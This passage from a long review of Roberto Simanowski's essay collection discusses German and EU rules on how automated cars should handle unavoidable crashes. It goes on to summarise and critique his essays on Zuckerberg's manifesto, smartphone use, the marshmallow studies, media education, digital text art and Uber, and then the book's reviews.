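Paulo and Kirchmair adapt a method called collective reflective equilibrium, in which a policy gains support the better it fits both public preferences and serious moral theories. They do not want to turn survey results directly into law, and they add human rights as a tie-breaker. On age, for example, the surveys conflict, a utilitarian might favour the young, and a Kantian would forbid the distinction. They then use the right to equality to rule out distinguishing by age. Their method gives some structure to the public negotiation of values that Simanowski calls for, though Hölzer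 objects that Paulo and Kirchmair don't explain how much weight to give preferences and theories when the two conflict.

### The German rules

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published twenty rules in June 2017. It allowed automated cars to be licensed only if they cause less harm than human drivers, and it wanted manufacturers to prevent dilemmas from arising. If an accident is unavoidable, human life takes priority over animals and property. According to Rule 8, genuine decisions between one life and another cannot be standardized or programmed in a way that is "ethically unquestionable".

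Rule 9, the core of the commission's answer, prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, as well as offsetting victims against one another. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", but people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not. A car therefore may not be programmed to save the youngest, but the rule leaves unclear whether it may steer towards one person to save four. The commission also held that passengers have no duty to die for others, though uninvolved people may not be sacrificed to save them.

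These rules had no legal force. The German parliament turned some of them into law with the Act on Autonomous Driving of 12 July 2021, which amended the Road Traffic Act. It requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must take account of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If every alternative endangers human life, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics.

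Parliament left out the commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another. The act neither requires a car to save the larger group nor expressly forbids it, and its duty to reduce harm can be read either way. It also doesn't specify whether a car should swerve or stay in its lane. The constitution still applies, so the omission does not amount to permission, but no court has yet had to decide how the ruling on hijacked airliners bears on cars.

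After a Mercedes representative suggested that the company's cars would put their occupants first, a German government decree of 2022 prohibited ranking the protection of other people below that of the occupants. European Union rules for fully automated vehicles, also from 2022, include the same prohibition and, like German law, ban weighing people by personal characteristics. German law therefore excludes two of the three rules tested on the publisher's example, the one that favours the passenger and the one that favours the youngest. It does not clearly settle whether cars may follow the third rule, minimizing deaths, which troubles Simanowski most.

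There is no sign that this had changed by 2026. Hölzer still described the act's three requirements as current law in December 2025. A further amendment to the Road Traffic Act went through parliament's transport committee in March 2026, but the aims listed in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (2026) concern matters such as digital vehicle papers and parking control, not crashes. According to a document printed by the Bundestag, the government had always intended the national rules to be interim, until the European Union harmonized the law. Few Germans have had a chance to test these rules. The digital industry association Bitkom complained in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that the move from trials to regular service had stalled in Germany while other countries were moving ahead.

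## The other six essays and the reviews

In his opening essay, "Bullshit and Fast Food", Simanowski discusses Mark Zuckerberg's 2017 proposal to let Facebook users decide for themselves what they were willing to see. He likes this plan no better than the death algorithm, though it is roughly the reverse. Every self-driving car of a given model follows the same rule, so somebody has to choose that rule for everyone.

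### Zuckerberg's global community

Zuckerberg published his manifesto, "Building Global Community", in February 2017. He described human history as a progression "from tribes to cities to nations" and wanted Facebook to help people take the next step. He admitted that social media reward short, striking messages and so encourage oversimplification and polarization. According to Portela, Simanowski treats the talk of community as a diversion from Facebook's drive to capture and sell its users' attention, and points out that Zuckerberg proposes to use another algorithm to address the damage done by algorithms.

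Simanowski argues against the plan in a later article, *The accidental cosmopolitanism of Facebook*. The article is probably close to the essay, since he compares Facebook to fast food in both. He recalls hearing about the Communist Manifesto every day in East Germany, and he calls Zuckerberg's text an equally ambitious plan to unite humanity, this time through communication.

Simanowski first criticizes the content settings, with which Zuckerberg wanted to let each user decide where to draw the line on nudity, violence, graphic content and profanity. Anyone who didn't answer would get whatever most people in their region had chosen, "like a referendum". Simanowski grants that this sounds better than censorship, but objects that users would pick their view of the world as shoppers pick products, which he calls "hyperconsumerism", and that people who have filtered out whatever offends them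 no longer need to negotiate common norms.

He adds that the settings put the individual above the group, which is a Western preference. In the 1990s, defenders of "Asian values" disputed that preference, and in the Bangkok Declaration of 1993 Asian governments qualified the claim that human rights are universal. Zuckerberg had therefore taken a side in an old argument, apparently without noticing. The regional default weakens this objection. Many people never change a default setting, so a large share of users would have lived under the majority norm of their region. That arrangement is less individualistic than Simanowski suggests, though it would hardly have brought anyone into a community larger than the nation.

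Simanowski then considers whether Facebook might unite people anyway. The cover of *Jihad vs. McWorld* (1995), by the political scientist Benjamin Barber, shows a woman in a burqa holding a can of Pepsi, which Simanowski takes to mean that people can buy Western goods and keep their own traditions. Small talk might bring people together in a way that soft drinks do not. The French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy imagined a community that did not depend on a common language, religion or nationality, because each of these binds some people by excluding others. For Nancy, even an empty "hello" expresses the wish to be with someone. Simanowski thinks this reads like a description of Facebook, where people keep in touch for its own sake.

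This leads to an unexpected defence of shallow people. Someone absorbed in selfies and entertainment takes no offence at other people's beliefs and is unlikely to join a holy war. Simanowski finds "good reasons" for this view before he rejects it. He argues that when modern society releases people from their traditions, they may feel lost, depending on their finances and temperament. They then look for somewhere to belong. Facebook provides this through groups and filters, while trolls and bots stir up hatred of outsiders, and the new borders can be stricter than the old ones.

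He also argues that indifference is not tolerance, because to tolerate something is to endure a difference that one notices. A man who thinks his neighbours' religion is false but defends their right to build a temple is tolerant. If he had never thought about their religion, he would be merely indifferent, and nobody could tell how he would react when they started building next door.

Simanowski mainly objects that Zuckerberg offers a "technological quick fix" for the problem of human rights and global community. He accuses Zuckerberg of knowing nothing about the long debate on the problem and of never asking whether technology could solve it. Zuckerberg claimed that the idea of a global community was uncontroversial when Facebook started, which Simanowski calls "utter nonsense".

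But Zuckerberg's ignorance doesn't prove that his plan would fail. Simanowski himself asks whether everyday use of Facebook might create a "cosmopolitanism from below", a phrase he takes from the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai. If sharing trivial posts did help people of different cultures live together, it would be odd to reject that result because Zuckerberg hadn't read Nancy. Simanowski's theorists can't settle whether it does help, because that is an empirical question.

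Still, the defence of shallowness does little to support the settings that Zuckerberg proposed. Only users who mind nudity or swearing need a filter, and it only hides what bothers them. When they meet the same disagreement in an election or at a school meeting, they have had no practice in living with it. So the criticism that the filters are a technological fix holds for the people who would use them, even if shallow sharing works for everyone else.

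Simanowski's alternative has its own drawback. He writes that a global community must restrict people's freedom to decide about their own lives when that freedom interferes with knowing about the lives of others. He doesn't say who would impose the restriction, or whether a devout user would have to look at pictures she finds obscene. By November 2018, Zuckerberg was promising to respect local content laws. Simanowski thinks this was appropriate after the disputes over fake news and hate speech, but it gave power back to the nation states that Zuckerberg had hoped to transcend in his manifesto. Simanowski briefly wonders whether critics should have supported the larger plan, then doubts it.

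### Smartphone zombies

The word "smombie" won the dictionary publisher Langenscheidt's contest for Germany's youth word of the year, according to The Independent's *Smartphone zombies are taking over our pavements*. In the second essay, according to Penguin Random House, Simanowski describes smombies as people who leave the physical world for the parallel universe of social networks. Portela reports that some of Simanowski's evidence comes from his own encounters with them.

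In *Why Facebook is Rescuing Us*, an excerpt from his book *Waste*, Simanowski explains why people are drawn to their phones. He starts from Blaise Pascal, who wrote in the seventeenth century that people are unhappy because they can't sit quietly in a room, where they would have to think about their own weakness and death. Television once filled the silence. Now people in waiting rooms and on buses reach for their phones, and online small talk keeps them from being alone with themselves. With heavy irony, Simanowski praises Facebook for answering "a basic social problem in a technical way". The same idea may underlie the essay on smombies, in which case they use their phones as a technological fix for the fear of emptiness.

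An encounter in the street is poor evidence for this. A passer-by sees someone bent over a phone, who may be reading a map or a message from her father. The columnist in The Independent considers the image a cliché and expects technology to enhance the lives of the next generation. The column also mentions newspaper reports of pedestrians hit by cars and of cyclists who had to swerve. Those are good reasons to look up when crossing a road, but they aren't evidence about the pedestrians' inner lives.

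### Marshmallow culture

Salon printed a passage from the book under the title *How the internet imperils good citizenship* (2018). In it, Simanowski calls the internet "Pandora's gift for our age". The Technical University of Munich's catalogue gives the third essay nearly the same title, so the passage almost certainly comes from that essay.

Simanowski begins with a *New Yorker* cartoon of Donald Trump's inauguration. The Chief Justice offers Trump one marshmallow now, or two marshmallows and the presidency if he can wait fifteen minutes. The joke refers to experiments the psychologist Walter Mischel ran between 1968 and 1974, in which four-year-olds could have one marshmallow at once or two if they waited for an adult to come back. When Mischel revisited them in 1980 and 1981, those who had been able to wait were better developed intellectually and socially.

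Simanowski uses this to make an argument about citizenship. He argues that ethical behaviour depends on resisting impulses, and that the internet weakens this ability because fun is always a click away. Students scroll through updates with their textbooks open, and a serious newspaper article has little chance against salacious fake news. The second marshmallow stands for a better life together, including a fairer distribution of wealth, help for refugees and protection of the environment.

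Later research has weakened the marshmallow study behind this argument. In *Rational snacking* (2013), Celeste Kidd, Holly Palmeri and Richard Aslin found that children waited about four times as long if the adult had kept an earlier promise. A child who takes the marshmallow at once may have learned not to trust adults. In 2018, Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan again compared how long children waited with how well they later did at school. They found a link half as strong as in the original studies, and it shrank by two thirds once they allowed for family background, home environment and early ability. The political lesson changes too, since voters who prefer an immediate benefit may have good reason to doubt that the larger one will arrive.

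Patience is also different from concern for others. The child who waits gets more sweets for itself, and an investor can wait thirty years for a return without ever thinking about refugees. Simanowski writes of the impulse to think "only of ourselves in the here and now", but Mischel tested only the "here and now" part of that impulse.

Simanowski leaves open how far the internet makes adults as impatient as four-year-olds. In a later article on media theory, Enrico Carocci of Roma Tre University treats impatience as a habit and examines how phones and platforms contribute to it. His formulation is more useful because researchers can measure whether a habit grows with use. If impatience does grow, it would matter for the book's central claim that the public should debate which values technology must respect, since such a debate needs people who will sit through an argument.

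### Traffic cops and detectives

It also needs people who understand what they are debating, the subject of the fourth essay. Portela says governments have spent two decades extending networks and encouraging schools to use digital tools. Simanowski compares the resulting lessons to the work of a traffic cop, who teaches people to get around competently and safely. He wants media education to be more like a criminal investigation, in which pupils find out what digital media do to privacy, work and democracy.

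If the subject were an app that shows short videos, a traffic cop would tell pupils to keep their accounts private and limit their time on it. A detective would want to know why the next video starts by itself and who earns money when it does.

The essay's evidence seems to be mostly about educational policy, where Simanowski has a real opponent. His Munich theses on media education, *Keine Bildung ohne Medien?*, begin with a 2009 German manifesto that called for the "meaningful, reflective and responsible" use of media. He contrasts it with a more far-reaching demand that a commission of the German media studies society made in 2010. The 2009 definition is already broader than road safety, but a pupil can use a platform responsibly without asking whether society should want it.

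This is the most practical of the six essays, and the closest to the book's remedy. If citizens are to settle their values before legislators write them into law, somebody has to teach them what is at stake. The essay's weakness is the image of the detective, who arrives because a crime has already happened. Simanowski kept the image in *Digitale Revolution und Bildung* (2021), where one chapter is titled "Mordkommission" (homicide squad). A class that starts by assuming a crime will look for a culprit, so a fair teacher would have to let pupils conclude that a technology has done more good than harm. Detectives also need the traffic cop's knowledge, because pupils who have tried to change their privacy settings are better placed to ask why the company hid them.

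### Text that nobody reads

"Cannibalism and New Media" is about written text that turns into what Penguin Random House calls a "postliterate object". Simanowski discussed the idea in *Digital Anthropophagy* (2010) and again in a 2020 keynote, *Literature and Digital Media*. The keynote is the best guide to what the essay probably contains.

The metaphor comes from the Brazilian modernist Oswald de Andrade, who in 1928 urged Brazilians to swallow European culture and digest it with irony rather than ignore it or submit to it. Simanowski argues that in digital art, the revered thing artists devour is text. He supports this with close readings of installations. In *Text Rain* (1999), by Romy Achituv and Camille Utterback, letters drift down a screen and come to rest on the projected images of visitors. The letters belong to a poem that a patient visitor could piece together, but hardly anyone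 tried, because it was more fun to catch them with an umbrella. Julius Popp's *Bit.Fall* (2006) drops water from hundreds of valves to form words from internet news, each of which lasts two or three seconds. For Simanowski, a similar installation with sand in place of letters is not cannibalism, because sand, unlike writing, has no cultural prestige to lose.

He sees the same change in computers, which began with typed commands and moved on to icons, photographs and video, but still run on text underneath. Caleb Larsen's *The Complete Works of W.S.* (2007) looks like an abstract picture made of coloured dots, but each dot stands for a letter of Shakespeare, and software can turn the picture back into the plays.

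This is a persuasive reading of the artworks and the most original part of the material, but it is weak as a diagnosis of culture. The artists designed *Text Rain* for play, and a visitor who ignores its poem may still read novels elsewhere. The argument is also only loosely connected to the book's central claim. One could link them by saying that people look at pictures while hidden text, the code, governs what they can do, but Simanowski's keynote is mainly about art and reading.

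### Uber in Rio de Janeiro and Hong Kong

Less is known about "Uber-Drive". According to Penguin Random House, Simanowski likens the sharing economy's impact to that of a heavy truck driving over a plastic bottle. Portela lists the damage that global service platforms do to labour rights among the book's subjects and says the essay draws on conversations with Uber drivers in Rio de Janeiro and Hong Kong.

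The comparison suggests a collision in which the stronger party barely notices the damage, and it fits the central claim well. An app can match passengers with drivers and calculate a fare, but whether a driver counts as an employee and who pays when he is ill are political questions. When a company leaves these questions to its terms of service, it decides them in its own favour.

Conversations during a ride can reveal what wage statistics don't measure, such as how a driver feels about taking orders from an app. But Simanowski met only people who were still driving, and those who had quit might have told him something different. He could also rate his drivers at the end of the trip, which gave them a reason to sound cheerful or at least to be careful about what they said.

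### The reviews

The reviews were favourable. Gilbey, writing in *Times Higher Education* in February 2019, called the language of the translation "aggressive and untamed" and compared reading the book to sharing a sleepless night train with a stranger who explains his view of the modern world. The prose reminded him of Kurt Vonnegut, and he could think of no higher praise. Gilbey, who writes science fiction, enjoyed how Simanowski borrows from the genre to unsettle readers.

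Portela reviewed the book later that year in *MATLIT*, a journal from Coimbra. He found Simanowski "always lucid, engaging and eloquent" and recommended the book to policymakers and engineers. He also described its tone as often polemical and some of its evidence as anecdotal, which is the closest either review comes to criticism. Portela works in Simanowski's field and interviewed him the following year, so he was a sympathetic reader from the start.

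*Choice*, a magazine that reviews books for American academic libraries, covered the book in May 2019, according to the bookseller Past Forward, and later named it an Outstanding Academic Title for 2019. About a tenth of the 6,000 titles that *Choice* reviews each year receive the award, according to UC Press's announcement of its own winners. The editors consider scholarship and originality, but also how useful a book is to undergraduates and their libraries, which favors a collection of short, provocative essays.

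No known review is hostile, but this is only weak evidence of agreement with Simanowski, because few reviews are known and neither Gilbey nor Portela tests the book's main arguments. For example, neither asks whether a car that always brakes in its own lane would avoid the dilemma in the title essay.

Portela's remark about anecdotes deserves more weight than he gives it, though it applies to some essays more than others. One driver's story is enough to show that platform work can leave a person without security, but showing that the sharing economy flattens whatever lies in its path would take figures on earnings and employment before and after Uber arrived. The essay on smombies has the same problem, since it needs evidence of what people are doing on their phones and what they would otherwise be doing. The case against Zuckerberg hardly suffers, because it rests on a published text and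 on distinctions that readers can check.
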